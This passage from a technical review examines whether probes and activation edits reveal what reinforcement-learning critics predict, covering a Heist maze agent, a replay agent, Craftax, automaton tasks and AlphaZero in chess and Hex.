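In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent must collect up to three keys in a fixed order: blue, green, then red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the last lock. Only the gem earns a reward, so the next key is strictly a stage on the way to the outcome. It affects the value through the number of steps that remain.

Researchers trained a reduced version of the cheese agent's network on this game to study how an agent chooses among targets. This version has five convolutional layers instead of 15, followed by three fully connected layers, fc1 to fc3. They trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, until its average reward was 9.99.

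In their first experiment, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm and had the agent walk through it once. At each step, they made four versions of the image that differed only in the object (a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem) and recorded the activations for each. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. These levels rose and fell almost in parallel as the agent walked, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in layer conv4a.

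Swapping only the object is a strong design because the walls, the agent's position and the distance to the object all stay the same. But in training, a blue key on the screen meant most of the level was still ahead, and a gem without keys meant the agent was nearly finished. A channel's activation could therefore represent either the object or the amount of work left, an ambiguity that matters for the critic.

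Activations over whole episodes suggest that they at least partly encode how much work the agent has left. In one channel of conv4a, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. Each time the agent collects an item, the activations around that item rise to nearly zero. The channel's mean rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. This quantity could be useful to a critic, since the value also rises as the remaining route gets shorter.

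The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a to see whether the shared channels contained separate features for the four objects. The autoencoders' features showed the same pattern of shared use at different levels.

### Reading the next target, layer by layer

Linear probes for the direction in which to move and for the next target gave these accuracies:

| Layer | Direction | Next target |
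|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The researchers conclude that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. One column rises while the other falls, which fits this account. The high accuracies for the target are less remarkable, because in an ordinary level the next target is always the first item in the fixed order that is still on the screen. A linear probe can supply that order itself. For example, a layer might have one feature for each key, equal to 1 if the key is on the screen and 0 otherwise. If the probe gives the blue key a score of 4, the green key 2 and the red key 1 when they are present, and gives the gem a constant 0.5, the item with the highest score is always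 the next target, even though the layer encodes only which keys are visible.

A probe could also infer the target from the value alone. If each of the four stages takes ten steps and the discount factor is 0.95, the value rises from 1.29 to 2.15 on the way to the blue key, to 3.58 on the way to the green key, to 5.99 on the way to the red key, and to 10 on the way to the gem. These ranges do not overlap, so the critic's output would be enough to identify the target in every state. Real levels differ in size and number of keys, which makes the ranges overlap, but a value-only baseline would probably still do much better than chance. The researchers could match the values by pairing a short level where the blue key is next with a long one where the red key is next.

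### What the drop at fc3 means for the value

The researchers describe fc3 as the point where the network compresses its information into action probabilities and a value. The probe's accuracy there is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four targets. This does not by itself show that the critic's estimate no longer depends on the target.

That conclusion would not follow even if the information were really gone at fc3, because this critic, like the invented exit-reading one, could use the target in an earlier layer and pass on only the result. And if the value head branches off before fc3, the drop there isn't evidence about what the critic receives, since the target could still be decoded at fc2 with 76.8% accuracy.

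There are also good reasons to doubt the probe's score in fc3. The probe for direction is at chance there too, yet the agent plays almost perfectly. If the agent's moves come from this layer, a linear probe should be able to find the direction in it. A probe should also guess the target better than chance if the layer holds a good estimate of the value, because late targets go with high values. The probe on all of conv1a, the first layer, scores 20.0%, although some single channels in that layer detect the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. In both layers, the probe probably missed information that was present, perhaps because of how it was fitted.

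In other agents, the target is still easy to find in the last layer before the output heads. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) examined an agent that moves through realistic rooms towards a target location shown in a picture. In the last layer before the policy and value heads, its activations cluster mainly by target, although two targets with very similar pictures share a cluster. Within each cluster, the activations are arranged by the direction the agent is facing and, less clearly, by its position, which a nonlinear decoder could recover. The target information is expected, because the agent receives the picture as an input at every step, but a critic that reads this layer could still use it.

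### Offsets and blank regions

To change the Heist agent's target, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with one item at the end of each arm and no locks. The agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials, even though going straight to the gem is the quickest way to the reward. The researchers then added the same number to every activation of one layer and recorded which item the agent collected first.

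| Layer | Number added | Item | Collected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

In conv1a, the best offset led the agent to the gem in 50% of trials. The researchers think the switch to green works because activations are normally higher later in a level, when the agent has already picked up the blue key. This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key in conv4a, or why a positive one does so in conv2a. They say they could not predict which offset would produce which target and had to try a range.

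They also warn that offsets put the network into states it doesn't reach in normal play. The problem is clearest in a related experiment in which they changed one channel at a single position. Most of the values that redirected the agent were far above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations.

Clamping is better evidence because it uses a value that occurs in normal play. The researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, which is roughly their value after the agent has collected the item there. The maze did not change and the agent could still enter every arm, but in every test it went to the unclamped one. When the researchers shuffled the items among the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whichever items they held. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Clamping therefore seems to remove a signal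 that there is something to do in an arm. It does not replace one key with another in the network's representation, so it is weak evidence that the agent uses the key identity that a probe decodes.

The researchers ran most of these experiments on one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at a single point in training. The negative regions also appeared in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed.

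They counted choices and did not record values, so the critic's response is unknown. The switch from blue to green is the most reliable, but it would be a poor place to look for that response. If each arm is five steps long and the agent takes the gem last, it walks 5 steps to the first key and 10 to each further item, 35 in all. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the value is 10 × 0.95³⁵, or 1.66, whichever key comes first. If the agent goes straight to the gem, the value is 10 × 0.95⁵, or 7.74. The offset in conv1a that sends the agent to the gem half of the time would be far more informative. The researcher would still have to check that this offset leaves the value unchanged in a maze that contains only the gem, because adding a constant to a whole layer can shift the critic's output without changing any target.

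Clamping poses a similar problem. If the critic estimates the remaining work from the negative regions, blanking three of them should raise the value because there appears to be less to do. The value would rise whether or not the critic distinguishes a green key from a blue one.

### A reward location held in memory

The targets are visible in the cheese maze and in Heist, but the agent in *Brain-like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has to remember where a reward is. In an arena of 5 × 5 squares, it must visit a checkpoint, for a reward of 0.5, and then a goal, for a reward of 1. Going directly to the goal gives no reward. After a while, the researchers move the checkpoint from one location, C1, to another, C2. They record the agent's value estimates before and after the move.

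The agent has two recurrent modules. One, modelled on the hippocampus, tracks the agent's position and recent rewards. The other, modelled on the prefrontal cortex, makes the decisions. A single linear layer turns the decision module's hidden state into both the action and the value, so the policy and the critic share this state. The two modules work separately while the agent moves. When the agent receives a reward, it stops and the modules exchange messages for several steps. During these steps, the hippocampal module often runs through a sequence of neighbouring locations, much like what neuroscientists call replay in the brains of resting rats.

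Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes probe to predict the checkpoint's location from the decision module's hidden state. When the agent first found the checkpoint at C2, the probe's accuracy rose gradually over the replay steps, and on later visits it was high from the start. The messages from the first module also predicted the location well.

To measure the value, the researchers stopped the clock after replay, let the agent wander at random for 100 steps, and recorded the critic's output at each location. Before the checkpoint moved, the values were highest along the route from the start through C1 to the goal. After the agent had found the new checkpoint several times, they were highest along the route through C2. The weights were fixed, so weight updates cannot explain the change. If the squares look the same to the agent before and after the move, the new values must come from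 information retained in its hidden state.

Of the three agents, this one comes closest to connecting a decoded location with the value. The critic's estimates and the probe's reading come from the same hidden state, and both move from C1 to C2. But the probe may only be detecting the change in value. A state that produces high values around C2 must differ from one that produces high values around C1, and a probe can learn that difference even if the state has no separate representation of the checkpoint's location. A simpler possibility is that the probe decodes the agent's own position. Replay begins when the agent has just received a reward, and at the checkpoint the agent is standing on the location that the probe has to predict. The first module tracks the agent's position, so its messages could carry that position and not the reward's location. Scoring the probe while the agent is on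 its way from the start to the checkpoint would avoid this overlap.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the messages from the first module to the decision module with noise or zeros, the agent collected less reward. Replacing the messages in the other direction made no difference. The agent also did worse the more steps of replay they masked. The decision module therefore uses the messages it receives, but these carry more than a location, and the researchers measured the agent's reward, not its map of values.

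Editing only the location would be a more direct test. A researcher could subtract the average hidden state for C1 from the average for C2 and add the result to the agent's hidden state before it has found the new checkpoint. If the critic uses the location, the highest values should move to the route through C2 without any replay. The researcher would have to let the network run for a few steps before recording the values. Because the value is a linear function of the hidden state, the edit at first changes it by the same amount on every square, which leaves the peak where it was. The peak can move only after the recurrent layer has combined the edited memory with the view from each new square.

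## Items and task progress: Craftax and hidden-state tasks

In the mazes, the reward or the next item had a location on the map. In games where the agent gathers materials and makes tools, the outcome is more often an item, a number of items or a stage of a longer task. A probe for such an outcome can easily succeed without detecting what the agent expects, because the agent's observations usually include what it is already carrying.

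### Items held and items still to come

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects wood, stone and iron, makes tools and fights monsters. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Crafter as Craftax-Classic and extended it into a harder game, also called Craftax. In Craftax-Classic, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. The agent can receive the game state, including the inventory, as a list of 1,345 numbers in Craftax-Classic or 8,268 in Craftax.

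The amount of iron the agent holds is one of the critic's inputs, so a probe for it only has to recover that input. The critic's value depends on future rewards, so what the agent will collect later is a more relevant label. If the agent holds two pieces of iron and will collect three more, the label for held iron is 2 and the label for future iron is 3. But those three pieces earn no reward directly, because only the first piece the agent collects counts as an achievement. The best label for a critic would be which new achievements the agent will complete.

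A probe for future achievements can still score well by decoding only the agent's current inventory. If the agent completes the same 20 achievements in every episode, the number remaining is 20 minus the number completed, and the agent's tools show many of the completed ones. A baseline that uses only the critic's value would also do well, since the value falls as fewer achievements remain.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) give direct evidence that their critic uses the items the agent currently holds. They trained an agent without memory on Craftax-Classic, using PPO for 10 billion steps. From each of 10,000 episodes, they took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through, and swapped only the inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, the critic gave both observations a lower value with the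 late inventory than with the early one. The critic uses the items mainly as a sign of how much reward is no longer available.

Naderi and colleagues also tested whether the critic combines the inventory with what is in view. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 3,483 states where it had the pickaxe and was facing a diamond, they removed the pickaxe, replaced the diamond with stone, or did both. In 95.6% of these states, the critic's value was highest when both were present. A similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe gave the same result in 87.7% of 6,567 states.

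However, a critic that adds 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any pickaxe would also pass this test, even though it values a diamond equally with and without the pickaxe. The inventory swaps suggest that a pickaxe alone may lower the value, which would rule out such a critic, but the success rate doesn't show how often this happened. A better test would compare how much the diamond adds to the value with and without the pickaxe. The researchers made this kind of comparison for water. In 98.5% of states with low health, visible water raised the value more when the agent's water supply was empty than when it was full.

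All of these edits changed the input, so they don't show whether the critic's hidden layers represent a particular future item. But they provide a way to measure how the value responds, which the probing studies below lack.

### Counts that the agent has to remember

One way to stop a probe from copying the inventory from the current image is to hide it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cropped the inventory out of Crafter's images. Agents with memory scored better than an agent without it, but worse than one that could see its inventory. If a probe recovered the held items from the memory of an agent that couldn't see its inventory, it could not have just copied them from the current image. The input baseline should then include past observations, because the agent may have seen itself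 collect each item.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) probes for remembered counts in a card game. The game deals 104 cards from four categories, and at every step the agent must say how many cards of one category have appeared. The agent's transformer can read the current block of up to 32 steps and a four-vector summary of everything earlier. A linear regression on the summary recovered all the counts almost perfectly.

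The agent also used the summary. It answered 98.9% of questions correctly, while an agent trained without a lasting summary answered 68.0% correctly. Repeatedly clearing the first agent's summary lowered its accuracy to well below 68.0%. When its summary was replaced with one from another task, the agent behaved according to that task.

The same network feeds the critic, but the counts are of little use for predicting value. If the agent answers nearly every question correctly whatever the counts are, its expected reward depends almost entirely on how many questions remain. The policy can therefore use a count that is decodable from layers it shares with the critic, even if that count has no effect on the value.

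### Probing a Craftax agent for its next goal

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of an agent in Craftax. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters and access to a buffer of past observations. The researchers trained it with PPO for a billion steps. They fitted linear probes to its activations to predict the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and its next interaction. These labels describe future events, so a probe can't predict them just by copying a single inventory number.

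The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate. The researchers explain that the observation and the inventory often make the best next action clear. For example, an agent that has wood but no pickaxe and is standing next to a crafting table will probably make a pickaxe.

They conclude that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals, which is a stronger claim than the probe scores support. An agent might work out its next goal from the observation and store the result, and the probe on the activations would still score no better than the baseline wherever the observation makes the goal obvious. A stronger test would use states that leave the goal open, such as one where the agent has the materials for a sword or a pickaxe but not both. If the probe on the activations predicted the choice and the baseline didn't, the network would have to be computing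 something about the goal that the baseline can't get from the observation.

The researchers also steered the agent with the probes' weight vectors, but this did not make it pursue other goals. The failure fits their conclusion, because a probe that detects wood and a nearby table has found the conditions under which the agent makes a pickaxe, not necessarily a goal that the policy uses. As in the Sokoban studies, the failure is weak evidence about the critic, because the researchers judged the steering by the agent's behavior.

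Changing the weights worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the fine-tuned agent's average reward on the new task.

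The researchers think each transplant strengthens a reflex for one familiar activity, such as gathering coal when it is nearby. The result shows that transplanting a few weights can redirect the policy, but it doesn't show what the critic predicts afterwards. The agent would hunt cows just as well even if its critic still predicted the original rewards. Recording the critic's value estimate with and without a cow in view, before and after the transplant, would show whether the expected outcome had changed too.

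### A hidden state that decides the reward

In Craftax, the observation reveals too much of the agent's progress. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built tasks in which the agent never sees its progress and has to work it out from past events. Each task is a finite automaton, which has a small set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every state and symbol. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the symbol. Otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it is choosing and how many steps are left. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

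In the task mod_3, for example, the symbols are binary digits and the agent wins if they form a number divisible by 3. The hidden state is the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3, which can't be determined from the latest digit alone. A new digit d changes the remainder from q to the remainder of 2q + d. After the digits 1, 0 and 1, the number is 5 and the remainder is 2.

Allchin fitted a linear probe to the policy's features to predict the hidden state, and scored it on episodes that it had not seen. The recovery score is

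recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If that guess is right 40% of the time and the probe is right 85% of the time, recovery is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The probe's lead over guessing is 45 points.

Allchin used a control task, based on Hewitt and Liang's, to test whether the probe could be succeeding by learning arbitrary labels. Allchin also trained the same kind of recurrent network to predict the true states directly. It was 100% accurate in the basic tasks, so when the reinforcement-learning agent scored lower, the cause was its training, not the size of its network.

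### When reward alone taught the state

The results depended on the training algorithm and the task. With A2C, an actor-critic algorithm simpler than PPO, the agent initially did little better than random play on mod_3, and the probe beat guessing by only 2 points. Training for five times as long raised the agent's success rate from 51% to 95% of the best possible rate and increased the probe's lead over guessing to 34 points. The same extra training had no effect on parity, where the agent wins if the number of 1s is even.

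PPO learned more, but its advantage shrank as the number of remainders grew. The table shows its results for divisibility by k. The last column compares them with those of an agent that also learned from labels of the true state.

| k | Success, relative to the best possible | Probe's lead over guessing | Share of the lead with state labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 26 points | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 36 points | 0.99 |
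| 5 | 0.72 | 24 points | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 30 points | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 33 points | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 19 points | 0.31 |

Allchin found that recovery is more likely to be low when the rules form a permutation automaton, which can be checked before any training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent can't forget the past and start afresh. Among 153 new random automata, average recovery was below 0.5 for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the 50 others.

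Agents rarely earned a high reward without a decodable state. Only 2 of the 106 agents with low recovery reached 85% of the best possible success rate. It was more common for an agent to have a decodable state but not use it well enough to earn a high reward. For example, in a task that rewards sequences ending in 1000, the probe's lead was 62 points, but the agent reached only 41% of the best possible success rate.

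### Editing the hidden state

To test whether the policy uses the decoded state, Allchin moved the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the policy's preferred action changed to the one the new state implies. As a control, Allchin repeated the test with an edit of equal size along a random direction.

| Training | Decoded direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and state labels (seven policies) | 32–68% | 0–21% |
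| Reward only, on sequences ending in 101 (five runs) | 4–47% | 4–7% |

The effect was clearest in agents that had been taught the hidden state. Three of the five agents trained on reward alone also responded more to the decoded direction than to a random one, so reward alone is sometimes enough to teach a policy to use the hidden state.

### What a critic needs to know about the state

Allchin tested actions, and an action can depend on the hidden state when the value doesn't. The exact value under the best possible play shows where this happens. Allchin computes it backwards from the end of the episode, where it is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. With r steps left in state q, it is

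V(q, r) = ½ · max V(q′, r − 1) + ½ · mean V(q′, r − 1)

where q′ is the state that follows each possible symbol. The first term covers a step on which the agent chooses, and the second covers a random one.

On parity, this value is 0.75 in both states at every step before the end, because the agent wins for certain if it chooses the last symbol and half the time if the environment does. A perfect critic can therefore ignore the hidden state, even though the policy needs it for the last move. A failed probe on that critic, or an edit to the state that left its value at 0.75, would not be evidence that the critic is flawed.

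A critic for mod_3 does need the state. Applying the formula gives these values:

| Steps left | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Two remainders always share a value, so a value-only baseline can't identify all three at any one step. A recurrent critic still has to distinguish the two that match, because their values can differ after the next digit. With two steps left, for example, remainders 1 and 2 both have a value of 0.56. If the next digit is 0, remainder 1 becomes 2, which has a value of 0, while remainder 2 becomes 1, which has a value of 0.75.

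This makes mod_3 a good task for testing whether a critic uses the information a probe decodes. With two steps left, a researcher could change the remembered remainder from 1 to 2 in a critic with its own recurrent network. The value should not change at first. If the next digit is 0, the value should then be 0.75, whereas it would be 0 without the edit. An edit that only pushed up the critic's output would raise the value immediately.

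## AlphaZero in chess and Hex: board concepts and the predicted result

In board games, as in Allchin's automaton tasks, the only reward depends on how the episode ends. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a critic that predicts the result of the game. Two research groups, one studying chess and the other Hex (a game about connecting two sides of a board), have probed such networks for patterns that human players consider important. Both groups probed layers that feed the policy head as well as the value head, and neither edited the activations.

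### Win, draw or loss

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1. A tree search uses both outputs to look ahead and choose a move. Training adjusts the network so that its value for each position is closer to the final result of the self-play game the position came from, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This target doesn't depend on how many moves were left in the game.

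In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps. In four fifths of its games, a player resigned as soon as the critic's value fell to −0.9 or below, an expected score of 5% or less. The critic's estimates therefore decided some of the results it later trained on.

The value is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so it doesn't determine how likely a draw is. A position with a 20% chance of a win and an 80% chance of a draw has a value of 0.2, as does one with a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss. Their values match, like those of the states in the two-exit maze. McGrath and colleagues probed for chess concepts such as material, a weighted count of the pieces, but not for the result.

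### Probing for chess concepts

The shared trunk of McGrath and colleagues' network has 20 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to the activations it receives. The activations after each block form 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 16,384 values. McGrath and colleagues took some of their labels from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function that adds up scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They probed for these scores and for their total. They also wrote code for 116 other labels, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

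The positions came from 100,000 human games. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and scored it on about 30,000. They split the data by position, not by game, so the training set could include positions one move away from a test position in the same game. This probably mattered little, because if a game has about 80 positions, the training set contains roughly one in 80 of all positions, and few test positions have an immediate neighbour in it.

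A linear probe with 16,384 inputs can easily overfit. McGrath and colleagues therefore used sparse probes, which for numerical labels minimise

mean squared error + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers balanced the data and, like Allchin, rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

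They compared these scores with those of probes on the raw input and probes trained to predict random numbers. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), adds a comparison with an untrained network. It also reports that the random-number probes scored zero everywhere, so the other probes weren't simply memorising positions.

Many scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The scores followed different patterns across the layers.

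| Label | Where a sparse linear probe can predict it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | R² above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's threat score | Best in an early layer of the trained network, then much worse |
| Stockfish's material score | Harder to predict from later layers after 100,000 steps |
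| Stockfish's imbalance score (for example, two bishops against a bishop and a knight) | Early layers, but not the last one |
| Piece count of one side | Everywhere, including the raw input |
| Difference in piece count | Only after training, and better in later layers |

The difference in piece count is a special case because it is a weighted sum of the network's inputs. The input has a separate grid for each type of piece on each side, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute the difference perfectly from the raw board with about 600 weights. The sparse probe is penalized for each weight. The reduction in error may justify that penalty for one side's total, which varies widely over a game, but the difference is usually close to zero, so there is less error to remove. The better scores in later layers therefore show that the trained network encodes the difference in fewer activations,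 as McGrath and colleagues also conclude. They don't show that the network computed something that was hard to read from the board.

The total-score probe's largest errors are more informative about future events. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's output favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore the coming capture because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture.

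The probe was trained to predict a score for the current board, but in these positions its output was closer to the score after the capture. This is the study's closest evidence that a probe can read an event the agent expects. But it rests on only 12 positions, and the probe read shared layers. Comparing the probe's output with the critic's value in the same positions would show whether the critic's value also reflects the loss of the queen.

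### Predicting the value from the concepts

To relate the concepts to the critic, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second kind of model. It predicts the value head's output from a list of concept scores c₁ to c_J:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_J c_J + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1 and is also the last step of AlphaZero's value head. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions by minimising the mean absolute error and repeated this for networks from different stages of training.

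In the first version, the concepts were the differences between the players in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Suppose the weight for a pawn is 0.2 and the others are in proportion. A player who is a pawn ahead in an otherwise equal position then has a predicted value of tanh(0.2), or 0.20. A player who is a rook ahead has a predicted value of 0.76 and is already likely to win, so an extra pawn raises the value only to 0.83.

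The second version used six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material gained a large weight first. King safety, threats and mobility became important at about 32,000 steps, while imbalance never did. The journal version repeats the analysis on three training runs.

This analysis measures the critic's output, unlike the steering experiments on the Sokoban and maze agents. It shows that the critic tends to give higher values to positions with more material, and roughly how much higher. If the critic's estimates were unrelated to material, the weight on material would have been close to zero.

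### Why the value head may ignore the probed direction

This regression predicts the critic's output from concept scores computed from the board. It doesn't use the hidden activations, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same weights even if they computed the value differently.

Suppose a trunk encodes the material difference along one direction and king safety along another, and the value head outputs the tanh of king safety alone. Both quantities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because players with more pieces usually have safer kings. A probe can read material perfectly, and a regression of the value on material gives it a weight of 0.8. Yet moving the activations along the material direction does not change the value. Adding king safety to the regression would reduce the weight of material to zero, but a researcher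 can only add features someone has thought of.

The timing during training is also inconclusive. Many concepts become decodable at about the same time as they gain weight in the regression, but AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changes rapidly in this period, so the whole network may be improving at once.

McGrath and colleagues point out that imbalance can't be decoded from the last layer of the trunk, which fits its negligible weight in the regression. But the threat and material scores also become harder to decode in later layers, even though both clearly help to predict the value. As in the Heist agent, earlier layers could use a concept and pass on only the result.

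The researchers acknowledge that their concept methods show correlation, not causation, and explain that an intervention would be difficult because some concepts can't change alone. For example, a queen shielding its king from attack can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check. They consider editing the activations instead, but warn that this could push the network far outside its normal range.

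Such an edit would suit positions where one side has given up a knight for an attack and the value is still about 0. A researcher could copy the component along the material direction into one of these positions from a position with equal material and a value that is also about 0. If the critic uses material, the value should rise for the player who gave up the knight. Carrying over the other position's value couldn't cause this rise, since the two values are the same. Putting a knight back on the board and running the network again would roughly estimate how large the rise should be.

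A sparse probe may be a poor source for the direction because it may use only one of several activations that carry the same information, and the edit would then leave the others unchanged. McGrath and colleagues describe a related problem with queen captures. If a channel marks the square of a threatened queen, a sparse probe may use only the squares where queens are threatened most often.

### Facts about the board and events to come

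Material is a fact about the present board, like the iron that a Craftax agent already holds, so an edit showing that the critic uses material would not reveal which future the critic predicts. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input, and nearly all of their labels fit this definition. Even a mate threat follows from the position and the rules, whether or not anyone goes on to give mate.

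The exception is a group of labels for whether the next move in the game was a capture on a particular square, such as e3. These labels depend on what happened next, but they record a human player's move rather than the move AlphaZero would have chosen. The results of these human games would also be unsuitable labels, because the critic predicts the result of AlphaZero's games against itself.

Self-play games would provide better labels, such as the final result, the pieces left at the end, or the material difference ten moves later. A probe for the later material difference would need the current material difference as a baseline, since a player who is a rook ahead usually still is ten moves later.

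### Recognising and using patterns in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. Players take turns filling a cell, and the first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move, and a draw is impossible. The agent's network has eight layers of 512 neurons, which feed both a policy output and a value output.

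The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, with no discount, so the probability of a win is (1 + V)/2. A value of 0.8 means a 90% chance of winning. Because there are only two possible results, the value already gives the critic's complete forecast of the winner.

The number of moves until the win is a different kind of label because, without a discount, quick and slow wins have the same value. In one endgame that Lovering and colleagues examined, every available move had a value above 0.99, and the agent took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations. The value would therefore poorly predict how many moves remain in won positions. Computing this number would also do little to improve the critic's value estimates, so a probe might find nothing.

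Lovering and colleagues probed for nine patterns from guides for Hex players. Seven of them concern connecting pieces or blocking a connection. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces are separated by two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't keep the pieces apart. The other two patterns mark cells that are pointless to fill, either because they can't affect the result (dead cells) or because they effectively belong to one player already (captured cells).

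The researchers generated about 2,500 boards for each pattern. For boards without the pattern, they scattered its pieces at random. Each pattern had a short-term version, in which other pieces connected it to the edges so that using it was enough to win, and a long-term version without these connections.

As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new linear probes on the resulting activations. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The researchers subtracted the control's accuracy from the original probe's and called the difference selectivity. They took the term from Hewitt and Liang, who randomised the labels instead of the inputs.

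The researchers also built 100 test boards for each pattern to find out whether the agent could use it. In the tests of the seven connection patterns, the opponent attacks and the agent loses unless it finds the right replies. The researchers needed these forced positions because the agent often ignores a quick win when a slow one is available. For dead and captured cells, the agent passes the test if it never fills them during the rest of the game.

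### Where the probes and the tests agree

At the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection patterns to win, and the probes detected most of them with high selectivity. The two patterns that involve ladders, which are races along an edge of the board, had low selectivity because the control probes also detected them easily. Dead and captured cells had lower scores on both measures, and the fully trained agent still made pointless moves in 25% of the tests. It may still recognise these cells. A wasted move doesn't change the result if the agent wins anyway, so training does little to make the policy or the critic keep track of them.

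Behaviour began to improve about halfway through training, before probe accuracy did, and both levelled off near the end. The tree search passed the tests earlier than the policy head did on its own. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a pattern and the network then learns it by imitating the search. The early successes are weak evidence about the critic, because on a forced board the search may find the winning reply by playing the game to its end, without a network that recognises the pattern.

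Long-term patterns were easiest to decode from the middle layers and short-term patterns from the last ones. The researchers found the same in networks with two and four layers. They did not test why, but suggest that short-term patterns may require information from the whole board and therefore more layers, or may be close to the output because they directly determine the next move.

The value could also explain the difference. A short-term pattern completes a chain between the player's edges, so the player is winning. Scattering the pattern's pieces usually breaks the chain. A probe could then tell most of these boards apart by detecting who is winning, and we would expect that information to be clearest in the last layers. Lovering and colleagues did not compare their probes with a value-only baseline, which would be easy to add.

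They also did not test whether the agent misuses a pattern when the network fails to recognise it, and they list this as a limitation. The two versions of each pattern would suit an experiment on the critic. A researcher could erase the bridge from the activations of a short-term board, where the win depends on the bridge, so the value should fall sharply. The same erasure on a long-term board should change the value much less. An edit that merely pushed the value down would probably lower it on both kinds of board, as long as neither value was already close to −1 or 1.

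### Later chess studies and Stockfish's network

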